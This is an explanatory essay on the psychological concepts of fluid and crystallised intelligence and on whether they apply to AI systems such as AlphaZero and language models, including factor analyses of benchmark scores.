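# Fluid Intelligence in Machines, and the Definitions of Intelligence That Rank Machines Below Humans

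## What psychologists mean by fluid and crystallised intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems without relying mainly on learned knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills gained from learning and culture. Psychologists introduced the two terms in the 1940s to describe differences between people, and AI researchers have since borrowed them to describe which abilities machines have and lack. Whether a machine can have fluid intelligence depends on whether the term refers to a pattern in test scores, a capacity for solving new problems, the source of later knowledge, or efficiency in learning. Whether machines rank below people in intelligence also depends on which definition of intelligence is used, since definitions differ in what they count.

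### Constructs, factors and g

Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists infer it from test results, much as they infer anxiety from questionnaires. They call this kind of attribute a construct. The inference starts from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Scores on tests of vocabulary, mental arithmetic, memory for digits and spatial puzzles all correlate positively across people, even though the tasks have little in common on the surface. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) ranks it among the most replicable findings in psychology.

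Factor analysis is the statistical method that condenses such a pattern into a few dimensions. In its simplest form it splits each person's standardised score on a test into two parts:

score on test j = λⱼ × g + eⱼ

Here g is the person's position on a dimension common to all the tests, λⱼ (the loading) is the strength of the link between test j and that dimension, and eⱼ is whatever is specific to the test, including chance error. If the specific parts do not correlate with one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would then correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The analyst starts with the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. Here 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the first loading, which must therefore be 0.8. With many tests, no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly,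 so software looks for the closest fit. Sometimes a group of tests, such as word tests, correlate with one another more strongly than the common dimension can explain, and the analyst adds a narrower factor for that group. The narrower factors usually correlate too, and analysing those correlations in turn puts a general factor at the top of a hierarchy.

That general factor, g, predicts health, income and educational attainment. Researchers do not seriously dispute that it exists as a statistical summary, but they disagree about its cause, because the same correlations could come from a single shared ability, several overlapping abilities, or abilities that strengthen one another as they grow. The method also depends on differences between people's scores, so a sample of people with identical scores would yield no correlations and no factor, however able they were.

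### From Hebb and Cattell to CHC theory

Raymond Cattell, a psychologist then at Harvard, introduced the words "fluid" and "crystallized" in a 1943 review of 44 adult intelligence tests. He thought most of them relied too heavily on verbal material and schooling. He defined fluid ability as a general ability to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", which rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which were originally formed through fluid ability but no longer required insight.

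The idea was only partly Cattell's. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reconstructs from letters how the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb presented two kinds of intelligence, A and B, at a conference in September 1941. Intelligence A was direct intellectual power, which depends on the maturing of the nervous system. Intelligence B was the lasting change in perception and behaviour that A produces. Within weeks Cattell sent Hebb a draft with much the same hypothesis. Hebb objected, and the published paper credited him with two thirds of the theory. Cattell later maintained that they had arrived at it independently, but Brown concludes that the ideas were Hebb's. Cattell added the claim that the fluid component is g, at least among children. Hebb said he was contrasting the capacity to develop new patterns of response with the working of patterns already developed, not intelligence with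 knowledge.

Cattell restated and tested the theory in 1963, and his student John Horn then enlarged it. Horn came to recognise nine or ten broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (Gf), crystallised intelligence (Gc), visual processing, processing speed and short-term memory. He rejected g altogether, whereas the American psychologist John Carroll accepted it. In 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g on top. In the late 1990s, test developers merged the two schemes into Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory without resolving the disagreement over g. The theory now guides the design of most major intelligence tests.

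The meaning of Gf has changed. Cattell's phrase "new or old" did not require a problem to be novel. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) describes the best indicators of Gf in the CHC model as novel problems that people solve deliberately and cannot solve by routine. Usage still varies, and researchers on ageing often use Gf to cover speed and memory as well as reasoning, as *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) openly does.

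### What the tests ask

The usual test of Gf is a matrix test, of which Raven's Progressive Matrices is the best known. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and chooses the figure that completes it. An easy item, put into words, might look like this:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, one dot | Square, two dots | Triangle, three dots |
| Square, one dot | Triangle, two dots | Circle, three dots |
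| Triangle, one dot | Circle, two dots | ? |

The answer is a square with three dots, which follows from two rules. Every row contains each shape once, and the number of dots rises by one from left to right. Harder items combine more rules and overlay the figures so that the parts are difficult to pick out. On the advanced version of Raven's test, accuracy falls from about 90% on the first items to about 10% on the last.

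A vocabulary item, the standard measure of Gc, is much simpler. The examiner asks, "What does *frugal* mean?", and an answer such as "careful with money" earns full credit. Someone who has never come across the word has almost no information from which to work out its meaning.

The two abilities are harder to separate than the items suggest, because the same problem can sometimes be solved with either one, and the answer alone does not show which was used. Horn's example was a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. The rest have two legs, and half of these are barefoot while the other half wear two shoes. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who knows algebra can let x be the number of one-legged patients, write x + 2 × (100 − x)/2, and simplify it to 100. A child who has never learned algebra can get the same answer by noticing that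 the two-legged patients also average one shoe each.

### Evidence that separates the two in people

The best-known evidence comes from ageing. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) analysed the scores of 1,660 American adults on the newest Wechsler scale, the most widely used clinical intelligence test for adults in the United States. They weighted the sample so that every age group had the same mix of education, and scored everyone against people aged 25 to 34, whose scores average about 100 with a standard deviation of about 15.

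| Age | Fluid reasoning | Verbal comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 101.2 | 100.9 |
| 45–54 | 95.0 | 103.7 |
| 70–74 | 85.0 | 100.9 |
| 85–90 | 78.1 | 94.1 |

Fluid reasoning is highest in the youngest group and about one and a half standard deviations lower in the oldest. Verbal comprehension, the scale's measure of Gc, peaks at 45 to 54 and changes little until the late seventies. However, each age group contains different people, and their generations differed in schooling and average scores. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* contrasts cross-sectional studies, which put the start of cognitive decline at around 20, with studies that follow the same people and find stability until about 60. The order of the peaks is therefore more certain than the ages at which they occur. Visual-spatial ability also declines almost exactly as fluid reasoning does, and processing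 speed falls further than either. The age curves therefore distinguish stored knowledge from nearly everything else on the test, but they are much weaker evidence that Gf is a separate ability. Many fluid tests are also timed, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning may be a loss of speed, as Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) point out in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*.

If Gc comes from instruction and Gf does not, extra schooling should raise Gc but not Gf. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues, 2015) found this pattern among young Swedish men who took a battery of tests before military service. The test date varied more or less at random, so some men had spent more days in school than others of the same age. Ten extra school days raised scores on synonyms and technical comprehension by about 1% of a standard deviation but did not raise scores on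 spatial and logic tests. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found a different pattern in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. It compared children on either side of a cut-off and found that schooling improved fluid intelligence and working memory as well as crystallised intelligence, with a standardised effect of around 0.15. The two results may both be right, since the first concerns a few extra days late in schooling and the second concerns months of schooling in childhood. Together they rule out the simple view that schooling adds knowledge without improving reasoning.

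Hebb's evidence came from brain injury. In Montreal in the late 1930s, he tested a man whose right temporal lobe had been removed to stop his seizures. The man scored one and a half standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes, block designs and similar non-verbal tasks. Other patients had badly damaged speech but largely intact non-verbal ability. Hebb also noticed that damage in adulthood often left vocabulary high, whereas damage around birth lowered both verbal and non-verbal abilities. This fits the idea that acquiring knowledge requires an intellectual power that isn't needed to retain it. However, there were few cases, and most of the early patients weren't tested before surgery. One man's IQ even rose from 83 to 94 after he lost both frontal lobes, a result Hebb blamed on the tests.

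Ghisletta and Lecerf report that in many factor-analytic studies, several factors describe the relations among broad abilities better than a single factor does. Critics of the theory reply that Gf is very close to g and that Gc adds little beyond it.

### Investment theory

According to Cattell's investment theory, the two abilities are separable but correlate because people use fluid intelligence to learn, and what they learn accumulates as crystallised intelligence. How much accumulates also depends on time, interest, memory and the chance to learn. In his 1941 letter to Hebb, Cattell compared crystallised ability to a "dead coral formation" whose outline shows how far the living process once reached. The theory explains why people who reason well tend to have large vocabularies, and why they keep those vocabularies after their reasoning declines.

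It also makes a prediction about growth. Among people who start with equal knowledge, those with higher Gf should gain more of it. Kievit and colleagues tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 24, of whom 566 took a matrix test and a vocabulary test twice, about a year and a half apart. They modelled the gain in vocabulary as

gain in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier matrix score

with a matching equation for gains on the matrix test. Investment theory requires a positive γ in the first equation and no corresponding effect of vocabulary in the second. The data showed positive effects in both directions, and a model with both fitted far better than one with the investment path alone. Reasoning did feed vocabulary, then, but vocabulary fed reasoning too, which Cattell's one-way account leaves out.

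Other studies do not reliably find even the first effect. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, reviewed eight earlier longitudinal studies and judged the evidence largely inconclusive, although most of those that tested the path from Gf to later gains in Gc found it positive. In their own sample of 341 German pupils, tested twice, one year apart, initial Gf did not significantly predict gains in Gc. A year is a short time for measuring growth in Gc, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect. Still, eighty years after the theory was proposed, evidence of this kind remains mixed.

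### What limits fluid intelligence

Psychologists disagree about why some people are better than others at matrix problems. Some attribute the difference to working memory, the small store in which people hold and update information while they think. Others attribute it to induction, the ability to discover the rule. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who first described g, had considered finding relations central to intelligence, and Cattell's definition of fluid ability resembles his view.

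The case for working memory rests on strong correlations. According to Chuderski's review, working memory capacity explains between half and three quarters of the variance in intelligence. Some of this overlap is an artefact of testing conditions. In one of the experiments he reviews, the two abilities shared all their variance when test-takers worked under a strict time limit, but only 36% when time was practically unlimited. In another study, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.74 once the researchers allowed for motivation, anxiety, openness and age.

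The evidence for induction is weaker. If strong solvers differed from weak ones mainly in discovering rules, teaching everyone the rules beforehand should make a matrix test a poorer measure of Gf. Researchers who tried this found that the test's correlation with working memory stayed the same or rose. Chuderski then simplified a reasoning task in stages. In the full version, participants saw pairs such as "A > B" and "C < B" and had to work out the order of four letters. Their scores correlated at 0.55 with a fluid intelligence factor. When participants only had to recognise a pair they had just seen, without ordering letters or finding a rule, the correlation was 0.58. It disappeared only when Chuderski also removed the sign between the letters, so that nothing linked them.

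Chuderski's working hypothesis is that the bottleneck is more basic than in either account, and lies in keeping elements bound to their roles (this letter on the left, that one on the right) for as long as the task lasts. A result from John Duncan and colleagues instead supports a bottleneck in combining several rules, because people with low IQs could manage a matrix-like test once they were able to deal with each rule separately. All of these experiments examine why people differ, which is a narrower question than what a problem requires of a solver. Every solver of an unfamiliar matrix has to find the rule somehow, whether or not rule-finding explains why human scores differ.

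### Whether Gf is g

In hierarchical models, fluid intelligence (Gf) often loads so strongly on the general factor (g) that the two are statistically indistinguishable, at least in samples of people with similar backgrounds. If they are the same thing, then fluid intelligence is general ability, and crystallised intelligence is what that ability has produced with the help of opportunity.

Results from single tests point the other way. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) reports that vocabulary tests consistently have some of the highest g loadings of any test, higher on average than tests of abstract reasoning. This is possible in a hierarchical model because a test's loading on g is its broad factor's loading on g multiplied by the test's loading on that factor. With invented figures, a matrix test would have a g loading of 1.0 × 0.65 = 0.65 and a vocabulary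 test 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. But the arithmetic does not explain why vocabulary is such a good guide to general ability. Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues argue that Gf is g and that vocabulary reflects its past investment, so their explanation is only as strong as investment theory. Sarraf and colleagues think it more likely that any one reasoning test measures only a part of Gf, while almost any broad vocabulary test measures most of Gc. They also propose two distinct general factors, an idea too new for others to have tested much. Some researchers still defend Horn's position that there is no g for Gf to be identical with.

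### When a test measures what it claims to measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Psychologists have two different ideas of what that requires. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out one of them in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawful relations with other constructs and with observations. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking them. Winter and colleagues follow this approach when they name three kinds of support for an IQ test: its parts correlate with one another, its factors match a theory, and its scores change with age as expected.

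Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations may be evidence that a test meets this condition, but they don't make the test valid. The condition excludes any factor that only summarises its tests, as an index of social class summarises income, education and occupation without causing them. Psychometricians call such a factor formative, and one that causes the scores reflective.

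Gf does well by the first standard. Its network is dense, and the failures of investment theory affect only one part of it. Its validity by the second standard is an open question, because nobody has settled which process produces the differences in scores, or whether a single process does. The network's links to ageing, schooling, injury and working memory also come from studies of people, so a machine's score on a matrix test does not show that any of them hold for the machine.

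### Terms for machines

The machines discussed here are mostly language models, neural networks that produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on computers. A model's parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set most of them in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, but a model can still pick up a rule or a task from examples and instructions in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules. A model's score on a benchmark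 can vary greatly depending on its harness, the software around it that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns.

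## Four things the term can mean when applied to a machine

### How AI writers took up the term

AI researchers adopted psychologists' tests before the terms "fluid" and "crystallised". In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed Psychometric AI, a field in which researchers would build machines to do well on every established test of mental ability. *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes their criterion, under which an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all such tests.

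The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a better-known proposal in *A challenge to Watson* (2011), just after IBM's question-answering program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. He offered to assemble a new battery of tests that would give any computer an IQ score. At the lower of the challenge's two levels, programmers could supply data and then add algorithms for organising it. At the higher level, they had to supply every algorithm before the machine received any data, and the machine had to organise the information by itself, as people do. Detterman would call a machine truly intelligent only if it passed at the higher level. The challenge does not mention fluid intelligence, but its higher level requires something close to Cattell's idea, a capacity that exists before knowledge and produces it.

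Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program had already beaten the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program, a third-year undergraduate project, had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Most test questions came in a few formats, and it tried the usual rules for two of them. Given 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it checked for one kind of progression after another until one fitted. It could pass tests it had not met before, although the programmers knew the types of question in advance. Psychologists could choose only questions that such programs failed, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared such a test to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Those letters distinguish people from current machines and need replacing whenever machines improve.

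Language models were harder to dismiss, because nobody had written rules for their answers. A common view was that training had given them much Gc and little Gf. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that Ilić and Gignac came to this view in 2024 after analysing scores on 12 benchmarks, and that they preferred the term "artificial general achievement". *Defining Intelligence* likewise finds more evidence of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the distinction between crystallised and fluid to understanding. It defines crystallised understanding as a principle that training has fixed in the parameters, and fluid understanding as the discovery of a new principle while working on a problem. Another 2025 paper, *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language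 Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, claims in its title to measure fluid intelligence itself.

By 2026 the claim was common on internet forums about AI. One version of the argument starts with the SAT, an American university entrance test. People who do well on it are usually competent at much else, but language models reached human scores while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. On this view, training gives models patterns for whatever the data cover well, and their ability to cope with anything else lags behind. People who hold the view concede that there is some evidence against it. For instance, models play the negotiation game Diplomacy without special training, and their chess has improved a lot since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training data has probably changed little. Most people who replied agreed with the argument. One added that training may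 also crystallise general habits, such as ways of exploring a problem and adjusting to new information, which makes the line between Gc and Gf harder to draw.

Proposed tests of fluid intelligence in machines include playing unfamiliar games, rediscovering knowledge that developers have deleted from a model, and learning from less data. A model could pass any one of these and fail the others, because they test different things.

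### Four definitions

| Fluid intelligence as | Definition | What must be true of machines |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical factor | The dimension that accounts for correlations among reasoning tests across a population | Comparable systems exist, differ from one another and take the same tests |
| A capacity to solve new problems | The ability to solve problems whose solutions the system has not already learned | Someone can say which problems are new to the system |
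| The source of later knowledge | A capacity that exists before a body of knowledge, does not depend on it, and produces it | The system has such a capacity, distinct from what it stores |
| Efficiency in learning | The skill a system gains on new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it uses | Someone can measure prior knowledge and experience on a scale that fits both people and machines |

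Psychologists can often use one word for all four meanings because they study people, who have similar brains and broadly similar childhoods. A pupil who does well on matrices is high on the factor by definition, has solved some unfamiliar problems, and probably learns quickly too. In a machine, one of these properties does not guarantee the others. An experimental machine unlike any other might solve new problems brilliantly, but there would be no population in which to find its factor. A language model can solve an unfamiliar puzzle in a conversation but retain nothing afterwards because its parameters stay fixed, so its capacity to solve new problems would not be a source of lasting knowledge. A system that became good at new problems only after an enormous amount of training would rank low under the definition in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which treats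 intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills.

### Differences among people and capacities they share

Under the statistical definition, a factor score gives a person's position on a dimension that an analyst derived from differences across a sample. "This model has fluid intelligence" is therefore a claim about how the model compares with others, whereas "this animal has colour vision" would be true or false even if no other animal existed. Factor analysis also cannot detect a mental capacity that everyone has to the same degree, however heavily the tests depend on it. Similarly, the number of legs explains almost none of the variation in runners' speed because nearly all runners have two, even though nobody could run without them.

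Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that ordinary IQ tests leave out some important elements of intelligence because almost all people have them. These elements appear only in tests for children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals. A tester cannot assume that a machine has them, and a programmer could even build a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly finds that psychometric research has little to offer on what sets human intelligence apart from that of animals or machines, because the purpose of that research is to explain why people's scores differ.

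The structure psychologists find across people might still also be the structure of abilities within each person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, with 101 adults aged 20 to 31 who each did nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days. The scores formed the usual hierarchy across people, with g at the top, but g was much weaker across one person's days, and the daily pattern varied from person to person. The researchers also used the relations they had found between people to predict each day's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. Once they had removed long-term trends such as practice, the predictions for almost all the tasks were no better than guessing the person's own average. Daily ups and downs may have causes of their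 own, such as changes in motivation, so the study does not rule out a general faculty, but it does show that a factor found across a population cannot serve as a description of one person's mind.

The sentence about the model can be meaningful if it refers to a cause behind the scores. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a cause inside each person that would explain the pattern, such as neural efficiency or a particular brain network. If Gf has such a cause, each person has some amount of it, and a machine might have it too, or something that does the same job. But anyone who claims this has to say what the cause is, and psychologists have not settled that even for people. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises AI papers that skip this question by assuming that g causes human performance and then using factor analysis to look for it in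 machines.

The statistical definition also needs a population, and machines do not form an obvious one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average machine ridiculous. Krakauer analyses language models as a population, but warns that each is engineered to improve on the last, so their scores could correlate for reasons other than a shared ability. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) avoids populations by plotting one agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and the agent is most general when it solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Capability and generality are properties of a single system, as a claim about one model requires, but neither is Gf.

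Most AI writers who say that a model has or lacks fluid intelligence mean that it can or cannot solve problems it has not learned to solve. They are not referring to a factor, and ranking high on a factor among models would not show that a model has this ability.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Cattell's investment theory treats fluid intelligence as the source of later knowledge, and some game-playing programs fit this idea surprisingly well. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at Go. Its neural networks immediately estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search procedure used those estimates to explore possible continuations. The networks resemble crystallised intelligence (Gc), because they store the results of earlier experience, and the search resembles fluid intelligence (Gf), because it works on the position at hand. On this comparison,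 the program's strength without search would be its Gc, and the improvement from search its Gf. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) draws a similar parallel with intuitive and deliberate thinking.

The parallel does not yet account for where the knowledge came from. According to DeepMind (2017), early versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games between human players, so much of their initial knowledge came from people's thinking. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the same way.

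Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learns. Its network starts with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. The search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that lead to good positions, or that it has seldom tried. How often the search visited each move determines a second set of probabilities, π. The program uses π to play both sides until the game ends with result z. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

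loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, and the search, after following it up, gives it 60%. Training pushes the network's figure towards 60%, so the program will favour that move in similar positions before it has searched at all.

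This is close to what Cattell had in mind. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that search finds strong moves from a single position but learns nothing that applies to other positions, whereas a network can generalise. AlphaZero's search procedure exists before training and is the same for chess, shogi and Go. Its knowledge comes from training and is specific to each game, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. Its chess knowledge included the 12 openings most popular with human players, which it discovered for itself. After four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version won 28 and drew 72 of their 100 games.

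The resemblance is incomplete. In Cattell's theory, fluid ability produces knowledge, but knowledge does not increase fluid ability. AlphaZero's network, however, makes its search more effective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and made up the difference by using the network to concentrate on promising lines. This relationship between knowledge and search is closer to what Kievit and colleagues found in adolescents, whose vocabulary and reasoning each helped the other to grow. AlphaZero's search also needs the exact rules of the game to simulate the consequences of a move, whereas fluid ability, as Cattell defined it, applies to relations of any kind, even when nobody has supplied the rules.

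Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, but a system can also learn one. *Thinker* (2023) describes an agent that uses reinforcement learning to learn how to search. The agent therefore acquires the procedure that corresponds to Gf from experience.

### Reasoning that comes from recorded knowledge

Cattell thought that babies are born with fluid ability and form their crystallised intelligence by using it, as *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* recounts. A language model starts with random parameters and cannot solve anything. Pretraining then fits it to text in which people recorded what they knew and often how they worked it out. Developers train it further after that, but *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that this later training works only if the model is large enough and has first learned to predict text.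 The model's reasoning skill therefore comes from training on recorded knowledge, which reverses Cattell's order.

Experiments on small models show how a network can learn a general procedure from particular examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes one in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network soon memorised the sums in its training set but failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had developed a general method that treats each number as a rotation around a circle. This happened only when the training penalised large parameters, because the penalty favours one compact method over many separate answers.

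That method works for only one kind of sum. A circuit called an induction head is more flexible. When a text mentions "Michael Jordan", one part of the circuit marks "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another part finds the mark and makes "Jordan" the likely next word. The circuit works just as well on random sequences, so training has stored a procedure for continuing repeated patterns, not just a fact about Michael Jordan. Researchers first identified induction heads in a two-layer model. The evidence that they contribute to in-context learning in large models is mostly behavioural.

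Induction heads are hard to classify if Gc means what a system has stored and Gf means what it works out on the spot, because the model stores the procedure in its parameters during training and then applies it to text it has never seen. All of a language model's abilities come from training, and some people call language models purely crystallised for that reason. But whether those abilities extend to new problems is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the training data contained and what counts as new.

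Human reasoning also depends partly on recorded knowledge, as the studies of schooling and vocabulary growth show. But children reason about objects and people long before they can read, whereas a language model starts with no ability to reason.

A model that can reason can gain further knowledge from its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning stores what worked in its successful attempts in its parameters, much as AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its search. In ordinary use the parameters don't change, so a solution the model works out for one user is lost when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it or developers later train on it. A person who works something out may remember it without anyone else's help.

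### The learning rule as a counterpart of Gf

If a language model's reasoning comes too late to be the source of its knowledge, its architecture and learning rule may be the better counterpart of human Gf. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts, and the learning rule is the algorithm that changes its parameters in response to errors. Both exist before training, and together they turn the training data into everything the model later knows. In pretraining they also come close to meeting the higher level of Detterman's challenge, because developers fix the algorithms first and the network then organises the information itself. A model also keeps its knowledge after developers stop running the learning rule that produced it, much as Hebb's patients often kept their vocabulary after brain damage in adulthood.

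If Gf means a model's architecture and learning rule, it cannot be tested directly, because an untrained network would do no better than chance on a multiple-choice matrix test, whatever its design. A newborn could not solve a matrix either, so this alone does not rule out the comparison with people. But a trained model's score also depends on its data. Two models with the same architecture and learning rule can score very differently because one trained on more or better text, so the score is a poor guide to Gf in this sense. Schooling causes a milder version of this problem in people.

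A learning rule is also too slow to be fluid ability in Cattell's sense. A person can find the pattern in an unfamiliar matrix within minutes, while pretraining changes parameters gradually over a vast number of examples. A language model's closest equivalent to solving the matrix is reasoning from material in its input, which it learns to do through training. Cattell's fluid ability both comes before knowledge and solves new problems, but in a language model the learning rule does the first and the trained model does the second.

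Cattell's order would survive if pretraining corresponded to evolution and not to schooling, because a model would then begin its working life with reasoning already in place, as a baby begins life with fluid ability. But pretraining gives a model facts and reasoning during the same process, whereas evolution does not supply a baby with a vocabulary or the dates of wars. There is good evidence that some reasoning in a trained model can survive without much of its stored knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed components that mattered only for particular inputs. The models became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their logical reasoning. However, the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning could have developed without the stored knowledge,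 as investment theory would require.

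## Whether machine test scores contain a fluid factor

If fluid intelligence (Gf) is a statistical factor, researchers can look for it in machines much as psychologists look for it in people, by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, then analysing the table of scores. The argument that they will find it begins with the observation that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, as people do across tests. Psychologists summarise the human pattern with a general factor (g), so, the argument goes, models have a general factor too. Since Gf lies very close to g in people, the models' factor may be Gf, or contain it.

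There is strong evidence that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and indices that put every model on one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depend on this correlation. The later steps of the argument are much weaker, because many different causes can produce the same correlations.

### What a single cause can produce

Suppose that three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. When k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is

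share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

which here gives (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or 87%. Now suppose that the tests have only one influence in common, training compute, which is the amount of calculation that developers spend on training a model. With every quantity standardised, each score could be

score = 0.894 × compute + 0.447 × something specific to the test

Any two tests then correlate at 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8, so differences in compute produce the whole pattern. The correlations would be the same whether compute built one general ability or improved three unrelated skills at the same time.

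Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare because, by this formula, they depend on the number of tests. If tests correlate at 0.5, roughly as they do in people, the first component explains 67% of the variance with three tests, 63% with four and 54% with twelve.

### The search for a separate reasoning factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac looked in language models for the abilities that psychologists find in people. In March 2024 they collected scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

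All the correlations between tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50% in people. The choice of tests explains some of this difference. Long tests contain less chance error, which raises their correlations, and the six shortest tests in the battery correlated at only 0.63. The battery also had no spatial tests, and in people verbal tests correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60.

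Ilić and Gignac did not find the four expected abilities. Their planned analysis produced negative variances for two of them, and a variance cannot be negative. They eventually settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor that combined reading with subject knowledge, and found no separate factor for fluid reasoning.

This is weak evidence against a fluid factor because, as they acknowledge, their tests of fluid reasoning were poor. Two of the three tests consisted of school mathematics. One question gives the ratio of boys to girls in a family of 180 children as 5 to 7, and asks how much each boy receives if the boys share $3,900. The third test, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, such as one of a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. None of the three resembled a matrix test. HellaSwag also correlated more strongly with a test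 of reading (0.95) than with the two mathematics tests (0.45 and 0.58), so the three tests did not form a group.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement. Krakauer summarizes them as deciding on achievement, which is firmer than their own conclusion. They thought the factor might reflect only achievement because an intelligence test must present something new, and models may have already learned much of what benchmarks ask. They also cited evidence that AI systems often failed to apply what they had learned to other tasks, and that language models made mistakes that even people of fairly low ability would avoid. These reasons come from outside the factor analysis, which cannot distinguish a model that reasons well from one that was trained on a wide range of material.

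Other researchers have found anywhere from one factor to eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight among 60 models on 44 tasks, and labels one of them graduate-level reasoning. But that factor draws on GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions require a lot of knowledge. The count of eight also depends on a lenient rule that keeps any factor explaining more variance than a single test contributes. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce many factors that pass this rule.

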